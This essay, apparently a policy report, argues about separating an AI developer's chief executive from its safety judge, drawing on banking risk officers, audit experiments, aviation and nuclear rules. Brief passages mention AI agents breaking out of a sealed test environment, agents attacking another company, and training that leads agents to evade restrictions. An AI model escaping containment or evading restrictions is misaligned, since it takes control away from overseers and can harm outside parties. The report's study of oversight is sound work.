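Adding a second judge can benefit society as a whole while leaving the company slightly worse off. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous and, for simplicity, that each dangerous one would certainly cause the accident in the example above if released. Compared with one judge, two independent judges stop 1.6 more dangerous models on average and block 8.1 more safe ones. Stopping a dangerous model saves the company 400 (the 500 it would have paid, less the 100 it would have gained), so the second judge saves it 640 but costs it 810 in blocked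 safe models. Society as a whole, including the company, saves 15,840 and loses the same 810. A company that looked only at its own losses might therefore rationally leave the second post empty. The calculation somewhat understates the second judge's value, since a company can often release a wrongly blocked model a few weeks later and so loses less than the full 100.

Research on combining opinions supports the basic idea. In *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) state that the average of several people's probability estimates is generally better than the individual estimates. However, this result is about averaging estimates, not giving each person a veto.

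No developer can say what r is for its own executives, but some conditions would clearly raise it. Two founders who have worked together for years, own similar stakes and read the same test report will probably make many of the same mistakes. If the test failed to bring out a dangerous ability, both will miss it, even if they read the report honestly. A second judge adds much more if they can order separate tests than if they only reread the first results.

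### Changing who pays the checker

The best field evidence that independence changes what checkers report comes from factories. Many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat must commission a yearly pollution audit, and they choose and pay the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator and 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

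- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit cost.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For soot and dust, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, but when engineers repeated the readings, 59% were over the limit. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

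Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully about the plants in the reformed group, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The Gujarat reform probably worked where paying for accuracy failed in the negotiation experiment because many of the auditors knew their readings were false, or had never taken any. Money and repeat checks can discourage deliberate lies, but they do much less to correct sincere mistakes. The reform also ended the auditors' dependence on the plants, while neither extra pay nor a private questionnaire made the advisers independent. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each contributed.

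The researchers also warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and AI development is very different from running a factory. The lesson carries over fairly well to test results, because a second team can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, much as a second team can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant. It carries over much less well to the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, because there is no correct reading to check that judgement against. The Gujarat regulator could also cut off a plant's water or electricity, and had done so to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. The researchers presume that plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports. Truthful reports about AI models would do less good if nobody who received them could act on them.

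### Why disclosing the conflict is not enough

A company that keeps one person in both roles could disclose the conflict of interest, but disclosure can make advice worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Disclosure is easy, and virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency*.

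In their experiment, which Cain describes in full in his dissertation, 147 students estimated the value of coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a figure. Estimators read the suggestion and saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away before making their estimate. They earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. In two other groups, advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, and only one of these groups' estimators were told this.

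The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Estimators discounted the advice more when the conflict was disclosed, by less than $2.50 on average, but the advice was $4 higher. Estimators who were told about the conflict were less accurate than those who weren't.

Cain and colleagues say the advisers exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to mark their figures down, and because they felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. Telling everyone the true value after each of the last three rounds didn't help the estimators, though three rounds is little time to learn.

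Later evidence on disclosure is mixed. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that laboratory experiments have had conflicting results, and that those favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies of laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, but a federal law barely changed average payments and led companies to pay more to fewer doctors.

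An AI developer's directors are better placed than the students because they can ask for the test results, hire their own experts and watch the same chief executive over several years. But they would still have to guess how much the conflict had affected the chief executive's judgement, and the chief executive probably couldn't tell them. The SEC's *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* includes the argument that publicising conflicts is unlikely to work, because self-serving bias is unconscious.

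Disclosure also does less for the public than it did for the students. An estimator who distrusted the advice could write down a different number. People put at risk by a release can learn about the chief executive's conflict of interest but may still have no say in whether the release goes ahead.

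## What is the case for putting safety under the chief executive?

The case for combining the roles is mostly that a chief executive has the power to act quickly on safety concerns. They can delay a launch, move engineers and pay for more tests in a single decision, while a separate head of safety has to ask other executives for each of these. This is a good reason to make the chief executive responsible for the company's risks, but a much weaker reason to make them the only person who judges whether those risks are acceptable.

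### Moving money, staff and dates at once

Suppose testers find that a model can break out of the sealed environment they run it in. To fix this, the company has to take engineers from the product teams, use computing power set aside for the next training run, and delay the release. A separate head of safety would have to negotiate with several executives, each of whom loses something by agreeing, while the chief executive can order all of it immediately.

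OpenAI, for example, responded to the Hugging Face break-in by moving 25% of its production engineers to security work around August 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. In September it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. A safety department probably couldn't take a quarter of another department's engineers on its own authority.

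But OpenAI did both of these things after its agents had attacked another company. This is evidence that top executives can act quickly once they are convinced, but it doesn't show who could have convinced them in June. Fixing the company's containment then would have required the chief executive's power, but the chief executive would not have known that anything was wrong without hearing from someone who doubted it.

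Stopping a release also takes much less power than reorganising a company. It requires no budget or staff, so a company can give someone else the authority to stop releases and leave the rest with the chief executive. OpenAI has done roughly this with its four-person Safety and Security Committee, even though Altman controls money and staff. According to Fortune (2025), the committee's remit ranges from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage users' mental health.

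### One person who can't pass the blame

When several people share responsibility for safety, each has an excuse after an accident. The chief executive can say that the head of safety approved the release, the head of safety can say that the department was understaffed, and the directors can say that nobody told them. A person who holds both roles loses those excuses and has a reason to be careful, because they expect to take all the blame.

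Putting safety under the chief executive works only if somebody can impose consequences on that person. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, and he was back within days. Nvidia's board later removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and then reinstated him. A columnist who had welcomed Huang's removal as a sign of accountability concluded a week later, in Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up*, that Nvidia's directors had lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's had. The two reversals suggest that a successful founder can be very hard to dismiss, even without the voting control Zuckerberg has at Meta, though neither proves that the chief executive deserved to go.

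When a court penalises a company, its shareholders bear most of the cost. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI had failed to contain experimental AI systems adequately. OpenAI disputes the allegation. Altman owns no shares in the company, so a large fine would cost him less directly than its investors.

Separating the roles can also make blame easier to assign. If a head of safety objects in writing and the chief executive releases the model anyway, it is clear later who made the decision and what they knew. A chief executive who judged the model alone can say the evidence was ambiguous and nobody objected. The accountability argument is a good reason to name one person who answers for the outcome, but that person can still have a separate head of safety who raises objections.

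### Safety departments for show

Musk responded to reports in February 2026 that xAI had dissolved its safety team by saying that separate safety departments often exist to reassure outsiders. On this view, such a department can have a respected head and publish good research without changing any product. It may even do harm if engineers come to see safety as someone else's job.

He had an interest in saying this because he was answering criticism of his own company, but OpenAI's history gives the complaint some support. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in 2024, and disbanded its Mission Alignment team in 2026. Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, left after less than a year. If management can close a team this easily, the team probably never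 had much power over management.

Even a formal review can be weak if the chief executive can get around it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, reportedly testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had told her its lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

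If her account is right, Musk's description fits that board to some extent. But OpenAI would not necessarily have been safer without it. If Altman had been the only judge of the model, there would have been no review to skip and nothing for Murati to question. The usual remedy for a department without power is to give it power, and abolishing it removes the people whose job is to object.

One could test whether a safety department is only for show by counting how often it has delayed or changed a launch against the company's wishes. Outsiders can't currently do this. As Tom's Guide notes, most users see only the finished product and never learn which researchers wanted more testing or whether anyone listened.

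### Safety added at the end comes too late

Much of what makes a model dangerous comes from choices early in its development, such as what data it learns from and which behaviour its training rewards. If training rewards an AI agent for finishing tasks by any means available, a test at the end may show that it evades restrictions. The safety team can then add filters or ask for a delay, but correcting the behaviour itself could mean repeating months of training.

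In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave similar reasons for putting safety and research under one executive. In a memo to staff, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work needed to be integrated with developing new models and to have an earlier, more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

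The pace he describes does make a separate final review harder. A four-week review is a minor inconvenience for a company that releases a model every six months, but it takes up two-thirds of the cycle for one that releases every six weeks, unless the reviewers start while the model is still in training.

This is probably the best argument in the case, because it would hold even if nobody at the company had a conflict of interest. But it concerns where safety engineers should work and when they should start. Chen's statement to Wired covers both shaping a model and deciding on its launch, which are different jobs. People who have spent six months making a model safer have a motive to believe they succeeded. A company could put most of its safety staff inside the research teams and keep a few evaluators outside them, reporting to a different boss and with access to the model from the start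 of training. The main drawback is that this would split up specialists who are already scarce.

The argument doesn't favour the chief executive in particular, either. OpenAI followed it by putting its safety staff under Glaese, a research executive, with Saachi Jain reporting to her as interim head of safety systems. The argument also treats the speed of development as fixed. An independent head of safety who heard that faster releases were causing coordination problems might propose slower releases. Glaese could propose that too, but she'd be asking the research organisation she helps lead to slow down.

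Stan reported that OpenAI's July merger was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research lead. The first attempt presumably did not solve the coordination problem, since Chen needed another one, although the faster pace might have undone whatever it achieved.

### Too few people to divide the work

At a developer with a dozen employees, the founder may be the only person who understands both how the model works and how it could cause harm. Appointing a separate head of safety could mean choosing someone who can't understand the tests, or taking the best engineer away from fixing the problems. Aviation regulators accept a version of this argument when they let small operators give one person several safety posts.

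An airline's size limits how many aircraft it can crash, but an AI company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small team with enough computing power, or one that modifies a powerful model someone else has published, might create as much risk as a large company.

A small developer also doesn't need a full-time employee to judge the few releases it makes each year. A director with the right expertise could hold a veto, or the company could pay outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Outsiders know less about the model and need extensive access to it, so they are a second-best option, but the founder would still have to answer to someone. The board could also agree in advance when the founder will stop holding both roles, for example when the company reaches 50 employees or trains its first model above a dangerous-capability threshold. This argument doesn't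 apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which are far too large.

### A chief executive who cares about safety

Some chief executives seem to put safety first, and Paul O'Neill, who ran the aluminium company Alcoa, is the usual example. A separate overseer might add little but delay under a leader like that. Altman would presumably say he cares about safety too. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI said in an essay credited to him, Brockman and the company that it would rather give up on superintelligence altogether than lose human control over the future by developing it. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the essay also said that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. That is OpenAI's own account of its motives, but a company that cared only about winning would probably not have paused.

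Altman also owns no shares in OpenAI, which removes one common reason for suspicion. He now regards owning none as a mistake because it confused people, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). But he still has to raise money and keep up with competitors, so he has a conflict of interest even though he doesn't stand to get rich from a release.

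Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023, argued in November 2026 that safety should not rest on trusting one person. She had seen how little a board may know, and said in an interview that the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Her principle doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of Altman. *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character* (Freese, 2026) points out that a responsible chief executive can leave, a cautious founder can change their mind, and investors can start to demand something else.

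Good intentions don't prevent honest mistakes. Tom's Hardware reported that David Robinson, OpenAI's former safety transparency lead, wants AI developers to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, which try to ensure that no single human error can cause a disaster. Even a well-meaning chief executive who makes safety decisions alone is the kind of single point of failure those industries try to eliminate.

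Outsiders also have trouble telling which chief executive to trust. In the interview that Infobae covered, the podcaster Raj Shamani asked Altman why he, Murati, Sutskever, Amodei and Musk had all gone their separate ways. Altman replied that many people come to trust only themselves to build this technology because the stakes are so high. If he is right, worrying about safety can make people less willing to let anyone else check them. When someone asked Altman at a conference whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know, and the public has much less information than he does.

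A developer can take the dangers seriously and still resist giving others the power to stop it. Wiblin, who is campaigning for more public pressure on AI companies, says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved the case and took it to a single court in Washington. Any order would expire after 45 days. If his description is accurate, Anthropic's concern about AI risk didn't lead it to favor a strong outside check, though one could defend strict limits on such a power as protection against political abuse.

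A chief executive who cares about safety still makes a difference, because a hostile one can deny a safety department staff and computing power. Separating the two roles works best under a chief executive who wants it to work, so it is odd to treat the chief executive's good character as a reason to combine them.

### Chief executives who also chair the board

There are too few leading AI developers to compare accident rates between those that combine the roles and those that don't. The nearest statistical evidence concerns chief executives who also chair their company's board. Dalton and colleagues (1998) pooled 31 studies of this arrangement in *Meta-Analytic Reviews of Board Composition, Leadership Structure, and Financial Performance* and found little evidence of a systematic relationship between combining the posts and company performance. Krause, Semadeni and Cannella (2014) also found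 no consistent effect on performance in *CEO Duality*, their review of later research.

These results weaken any claim that concentrating power at the top generally ruins companies or generally helps them. They provide very little evidence about rare disasters. To use invented figures, if combining the posts doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%, and each disaster destroyed half of a company's value, the average return would fall by only half a percentage point a year. A single company's return might easily vary by 35 points from year to year, so a study with 500 company-years of each kind would estimate the difference with a standard error of about 2.2 points. Researchers would need nearly 40,000 company-years of each kind before the half-point difference was twice the standard error.

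Even a study that large would measure only shareholders' losses. If an AI accident mostly harmed people outside the company, the company's financial results could still look healthy.

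## How do banks keep risk control apart from profit?

Large banks have a chief risk officer, who oversees the risks that others at the bank take to make money. Regulators expect this officer to have no responsibility for revenue and no second executive post, and they expect the board to control the officer's appointment and removal. US banks with stronger risk officers generally did better in the 2008 financial crisis, though this may be partly because cautious banks were more likely to appoint them. Having the post doesn't protect a firm if its board sides with the chief executive over the risk officer, as MF Global's did, or if the firm leaves the post empty for months, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

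### The chief risk officer's job

Suppose a bank's traders want to buy $3 billion of one government's bonds. The board has already approved the bank's risk appetite, meaning how much of each kind of risk the bank will take, and the chief risk officer has turned that into limits, including $2 billion for any single government. The officer's staff estimate how much the bank would lose if the bonds fell in price, without relying on the traders' figures. The traders can stay within the limit or ask for a higher one, and the officer can oppose that request in front of management and, if necessary, the board. The traders remain responsible for the risk they take. In the three lines model, they are the first line and the officer leads the second.

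The main international guidance on the chief risk officer's job is *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), from the Basel Committee, which brings together bank regulators from around the world. In early 2026 the committee restated the principles in a draft, *Corporate governance* (2026), under which the officer also takes part in strategic planning, decisions about new products and the design of pay.

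Taking part in decisions can make the officer less independent, because someone who has approved a loan will find it awkward to criticise it a year later. The committee notes that some banks therefore let the officer veto loans but not approve them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves releases, could face the same difficulty if an approved model turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

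### What regulators require

The Basel Committee's guidance rules out "dual-hatting", in which the chief risk officer holds a second job, because the officer would then have their own decisions to defend. A finance chief who was also the risk officer, for example, would have to decide whether to warn the board about their own funding plan. The committee makes an exception for smaller banks that can't afford separate people, but only if the two roles are compatible and the bank keeps its checks and balances. Its example is a chief risk officer who also leads on one particular kind of risk, so the exception doesn't support a chief executive also serving as risk officer.

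The committee's decisions have no legal force, and national regulators choose how to apply them. The committee wrote that senior managers should not "in principle" hold both posts. Bahrain went further and banned this in rule *HC-6.6.4* (2018) of its banking rulebook.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and sets "heightened standards" for the large ones. It developed them after the 2008 crisis and formally adopted them in 2014 as Appendix D to Part 30 of its regulations. They differ from the international guidance mainly in where they place the risk officer and how they handle a disagreement between that officer and the chief executive.

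| | Basel Committee | OCC |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the business | No second executive post and no responsibility for revenue | No executive of a revenue, operations or technology unit may oversee the risk department |
| Place in the company | Reports directly to the board or its risk committee | One level below the chief executive, with unrestricted access to the board |
| Appointment and removal | The board or its risk committee approves; the bank announces a removal publicly and discusses the reasons with its supervisor | The board or its risk committee approves |
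| Pay | The board or its risk committee approves pay and the department's budget | The board or its risk committee approves pay |
| Disagreement with the chief executive | The officer can meet the board without executives present | The risk department must tell the board about significant disagreements |

Under the US rule, a bank's risk department must tell both the chief executive and the board if its assessment differs significantly from a trading unit's. It must also tell the board if its assessment differs significantly from the chief executive's, or if the chief executive breaks the bank's risk rules or lets others break them. The chief executive therefore can't settle a disagreement privately by overruling the risk department.

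Neither text has changed much since its adoption, but US regulators are loosening their approach. The international restatement, the Basel Committee's *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), contains no new policy. It cuts the total volume of the committee's guidance by about 75%, and the committee planned to finalise it in the second half of 2026.

In December 2025, the OCC (2025) proposed applying the heightened standards only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, instead of $50 billion. That would cut the number of organisations covered from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*. The OCC also asked whether banks should have more freedom to decide which department does what. The threshold in the regulations was still $50 billion in late August 2026.

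The OCC and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, have already made two other changes. Their *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) amended Part 30, so a bank's risk framework no longer has to cover damage to its reputation. Their other rule took effect on November 2, 2026. As Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency For Supervisory And Enforcement* explains, an examiner can now issue a formal warning only if a bank has broken a banking law or regulation, or if its imprudent conduct has caused or could cause material financial harm. An examiner who found a chief executive pressuring the risk officer would probably have to explain how that could cost the bank money.

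### Do banks with stronger risk officers do better?

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) studied the 72 of the 100 largest US bank holding companies at the end of 2007 that had listed shares and published the necessary filings. They scored each company on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The score also included how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Relative pay is a clever measure because a company can give a powerless executive a title but rarely pays one well.

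They measured tail risk, which is the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. During the crisis, companies that had scored higher beforehand had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk the next year.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, 2012) compares share returns and return on equity at 372 US banks during 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board did significantly better than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results. The finding on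 reporting lines is the most relevant statistical evidence available on whether an AI developer's head of safety should report only to the chief executive, although it comes from one industry in one crisis.

Both studies face the problem of reverse causation, since a bank may appoint a strong risk officer because it is already cautious. Suppose, for example, that 50 cautious banks each have a 5% chance of failing in a crisis, 50 aggressive banks each have a 15% chance, and risk officers have no effect on either figure. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the aggressive ones have strong risk officers, the expected failure rate is 7% among banks with strong officers and 13% among the rest. A researcher who couldn't see which banks were cautious might conclude that strong officers had nearly halved the risk.

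The bias can also run the other way. A bank that takes large risks has more reason to hire a strong officer, and a bank that has just lost a lot of money often appoints one, so a useful officer can appear to have no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with some of this by using the previous year's score and comparing each company with itself over time. That comparison removes the effect of any lasting difference in caution between companies, but not the effect of a new chief executive who makes the bank more cautious and also promotes the risk officer. Aebi and colleagues compared different banks in a single crisis, so their results are less protected against this bias.

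Other research suggests that appointing a risk officer can backfire. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, 2017) found that large US banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that later caused heavy losses. The paper argues that the officers saw their job as getting the best return for the risk, and that traders became less careful because someone else was now watching. The second explanation resembles Musk's complaint about separate safety departments. The paper's finding doesn't necessarily contradict that of Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured how much power the risk officer had, not just whether the bank had one.

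### The risk officer who objected at MF Global

Jon Corzine, formerly head of Goldman Sachs and governor of New Jersey, became chairman and chief executive of the US futures broker MF Global in March 2010. The company was losing money, and he wanted it to earn more by trading on its own account. He pushed it to invest heavily in the bonds of European governments in financial difficulty, including Italy and Spain. MF Global bought the bonds with borrowed money and used them as security for the loans. The bonds paid more interest than the loans cost, and accounting rules let the company record the profit when it made the trade.

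If the bonds fell in price, MF Global would have to hand over more cash as security, even if every government eventually paid in full. Michael Roseman, the chief risk officer, warned about this as the position grew and took his concerns to the board. The directors raised the limit anyway, to $4.75 billion by the end of 2010. Roseman lost his job early the next year, and his successor, Michael Stockman, reported to the chief operating officer. A 2012 staff report for the House subcommittee that investigated the collapse found that Corzine had created an atmosphere in which nobody could challenge his decisions, though it would be hard to prove that Roseman lost his job because of his objections.

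By October 2011 the position had reached about $6.3 billion. As confidence in the company collapsed, it needed more and more cash, and it filed for bankruptcy on October 31. In its last days it had used customers' money to meet its own obligations, which left customers about $1.6 billion short. They got their money back after more than two years.

Roseman had access to the board, which many safety officers at AI developers may lack, and he used it. He had no veto, so he needed to persuade the directors. Corzine chaired their meetings and had a famous record as a trader, and they had hired him to save the company. In August 2011 MF Global sold bonds that would pay an extra percentage point of interest if he left for a job in the federal government. Directors who depend that heavily on a chief executive are unlikely to overrule him on a risk officer's word, and the founders of the leading AI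 developers are at least as hard to replace.

### Eight months without a risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer left the role in April 2022, and her successor started about eight months later. Federal Reserve rules already required a banking group of that size to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The post was vacant while interest rates rose sharply, and rising rates were the main danger to the bank.

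Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led an official review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. It bought most of those bonds while it still had a chief risk officer, so the later vacancy didn't create the problem, but it left no one in that role to press management to fix it.

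The bank's own tests had shown that it was breaching its limits on interest-rate risk. In April 2022, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits there. This made the risk look smaller without reducing it, and Barr's review found that they had little evidence for the change. An AI developer could make the same mistake by loosening a safety threshold after a worrying test result.

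Senior managers' pay depended on short-term profits and the share price, with no measure of risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows the danger of this arrangement. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Supervisors had 31 open findings against it at the time, about three times as many as at similar banks. Barr concluded in his review that the supervisors had not pushed hard enough to get the problems fixed.

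### What carries over to AI developers

A developer could adopt the bank rules on hiring, pay and disagreement almost unchanged, because they don't depend on the kind of risk the officer oversees. If a head of safety thought the filters on a new hacking model were too weak and the chief executive disagreed, a version of the OCC's rule would require the head of safety to tell the directors. Reporting is easier when it is a duty rather than a right, because an officer who chooses to go over the chief executive's head looks disloyal, while one who has to report every serious disagreement is only following procedure.

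AI developers could also easily copy the Basel Committee's rule on removals. A bank that removes its chief risk officer has to announce it and discuss the reasons with its supervisor, which makes it riskier to dismiss someone for objecting. When Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026, outsiders learned of it from news reports.

The ban on dual-hatting would be more disruptive. It would rule out OpenAI's decision to put Glaese in charge of both safety and research, and it would stop a chief science officer from serving as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The committee also advises banks not to let risk managers oversee activities they used to run. At an AI developer, an engineer who had built a filter couldn't later join the safety department and judge whether it works. Specialists are so scarce that a developer might struggle to follow that rule strictly.

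A bank's risk officer also has much better data than the head of safety at an AI developer. Suppose a bank with 100,000 loans expects 1.5% of borrowers to default in a year, and 2% do. If the defaults are unrelated, chance would rarely account for more than about 80 of the 500 extra defaults, so the bank learns within a year that its estimate was wrong. An AI developer has no comparable record to check its estimates against. The difference is smaller for the disasters that matter most, because banks have few examples of those either. Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, had never seen customers withdraw money as fast as they did just before it failed.

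Capital rules give a bank's risk estimates immediate financial consequences. A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, largely shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In a simple version of the international rules, a $100 million loan to a company requires $8 million of capital, and a loan of the same size rated half as risky requires $4 million. An AI developer doesn't have to hold any extra capital when its evaluators double their estimate of a model's residual risk.

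Large banks also have teams of government examiners who monitor them all year, see confidential records and can order changes. OpenAI's embedded assessors are the closest equivalent at an AI developer, but they have no announced power over releases. The head of safety role at an AI developer therefore has less outside support than a bank's risk officer role, so its protection inside the company matters more.

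The two jobs also protect different people. A bank's risk officer mostly protects the bank. The OCC defines risk appetite as the risk that the board and management are willing to take to achieve the bank's goals. The Basel Committee, though, puts depositors' interests ahead of shareholders' at retail banks, and preventing a bank failure also protects depositors, other banks and taxpayers. Protecting an AI developer does much less for outsiders, because a criminal could use its model to attack a hospital without costing the developer much. A developer that copied the bank rules would therefore also have to tell the officer to count harm to people outside the company.

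## How do aviation, nuclear power and medicine divide the roles?

Airlines, nuclear operators and drug makers all hold senior management responsible for safety and have somebody else check it. They differ mainly in how much power the checker has. An airline's safety manager advises the chief executive, an inspector at a nuclear plant can hold up a piece of work, and a drug maker in the European Union can't sell a batch of medicine until a named professional has certified it. European rules for aviation and medicines do let one person hold both posts in some small businesses. AI developers could copy most of these arrangements, but their checkers would have much less to check against.

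### The accountable executive in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, covers both roles in Annex 19 to its founding treaty. An airline must name an accountable executive, who answers for its safety management system, and appoint a safety manager to run it. The system is the company's organised way of finding hazards, deciding whether the risk is acceptable and checking that its precautions work.

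Under the US rules, Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Safety Management Systems*), the accountable executive is usually the chief executive. This person has the final say over operations, controls the money and the staff, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety.

Part 5 makes whoever controls the money legally accountable for safety. If an airline's safety staff ask for two more mechanics on the night shift, the executive who refuses to pay for them is responsible for the consequences.

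Under Part 5, the accountable executive owns the risk, but other people must also check it. The executive must appoint enough managers to help find hazards, monitor the precautions and report back regularly. The company must write down which levels of management may accept a risk, and give employees a confidential way to report problems without fear of reprisal. Companies that both design and build an aircraft must also send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a summary of those reports every six months, so a chief executive who ignored repeated complaints about the same part would know that the regulator was going to hear about them. If there were a regulator to receive them, an AI developer could easily send similar summaries of its evaluators' complaints.

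A separate US rule requires airlines to have a full-time director of safety. Airlines must also set out the duties and authority of their required managers in their manuals, according to the eCFR. These safety managers are less independent than a bank's chief risk officer. ICAO's guidance gives them direct access to the accountable executive, but neither Annex 19 nor Part 5 requires them to report to the board. This arrangement is step 2 on the five-step scale.

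Airlines can probably manage with a fairly weak safety manager because other people can stop a flight. On a US scheduled airline, the captain and a dispatcher must both sign a release before departure, and they may sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely. Either can refuse without the chief executive's agreement. Regulators also approve the aircraft designs and license the pilots. An AI developer that copied only the accountable executive and the safety manager would be copying the weakest part of the system.

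### When a small operator can combine the posts

European aviation guidance has the clearest exception. Rule ORO.GEN.200 requires aircraft operators to have a management system that covers safety, and regulators publish an approved way to comply. The UK kept this approach after leaving the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority's version, *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1);(2);(3);(5) Management system*, applies to "non-complex" operators. Such an operator should name a safety manager, who "may be the accountable manager", the European term for the accountable executive. The owner of a company with two sightseeing helicopters can therefore be both its accountable manager and its safety manager.

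Several conditions limit the exception:

- The operator has to be small. With more than 20 full-time-equivalent staff in the regulated activity, it counts as complex, according to EHEST's *Safety Management Toolkit*, a guide for helicopter operators from about 2014.
- Its flying can't be too risky. A regulator may also treat a smaller operator as complex, for example because it flies offshore or in mountains.
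- It still has to assess hazards, document how it manages changes that affect safety, and keep an emergency plan.
- People who aren't responsible for an activity have to audit it.
- The regulator has to agree. A new safety manager doesn't normally need prior approval, but Sassofia (2021), a training company, notes that one who is also the accountable manager does.

An AI version of the exception would need something like the second condition, because a small team can also build a dangerous model.

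The US exception is much narrower. Part 5 excuses an operator from appointing safety managers and running a confidential reporting system only if a single pilot does all the work needed to operate the aircraft safely, so there are no employees who could report anything.

Larger European operators can't give the chief executive both posts in this way, but they have more freedom than banks. Under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system*, a complex operator should have a safety manager and a safety review board. The accountable manager normally chairs that board, so the safety manager can't use it to bypass the chief executive. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, also states in *FAQ n.19148* that no guidance prevents what a banking regulator would call dual-hatting, where a complex operator's safety manager holds another of the required management posts, such as head of flight operations.

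Some aviation advice is stricter. *Safety Manager*, a guidance article, recommends that even in a small organisation the person responsible for the safety system should not directly manage operations, because of the possible conflict of interest.

### Independence from cost and schedule at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each nuclear plant it licenses to have a quality assurance programme, which is planned work to ensure that safety equipment will perform when needed. *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (eCFR), Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, lists 18 criteria for these programmes in Appendix B. Under Criterion I, quality staff must have enough authority to identify problems and verify the solutions. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to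 safety considerations".

Criterion I leaves the company free to choose its own structure, and the quality staff can work for the chief executive. But their manager shouldn't be someone who has to choose between backing them and meeting a deadline. OpenAI's merger of safety and research under Mia Glaese would be hard to reconcile with Criterion I.

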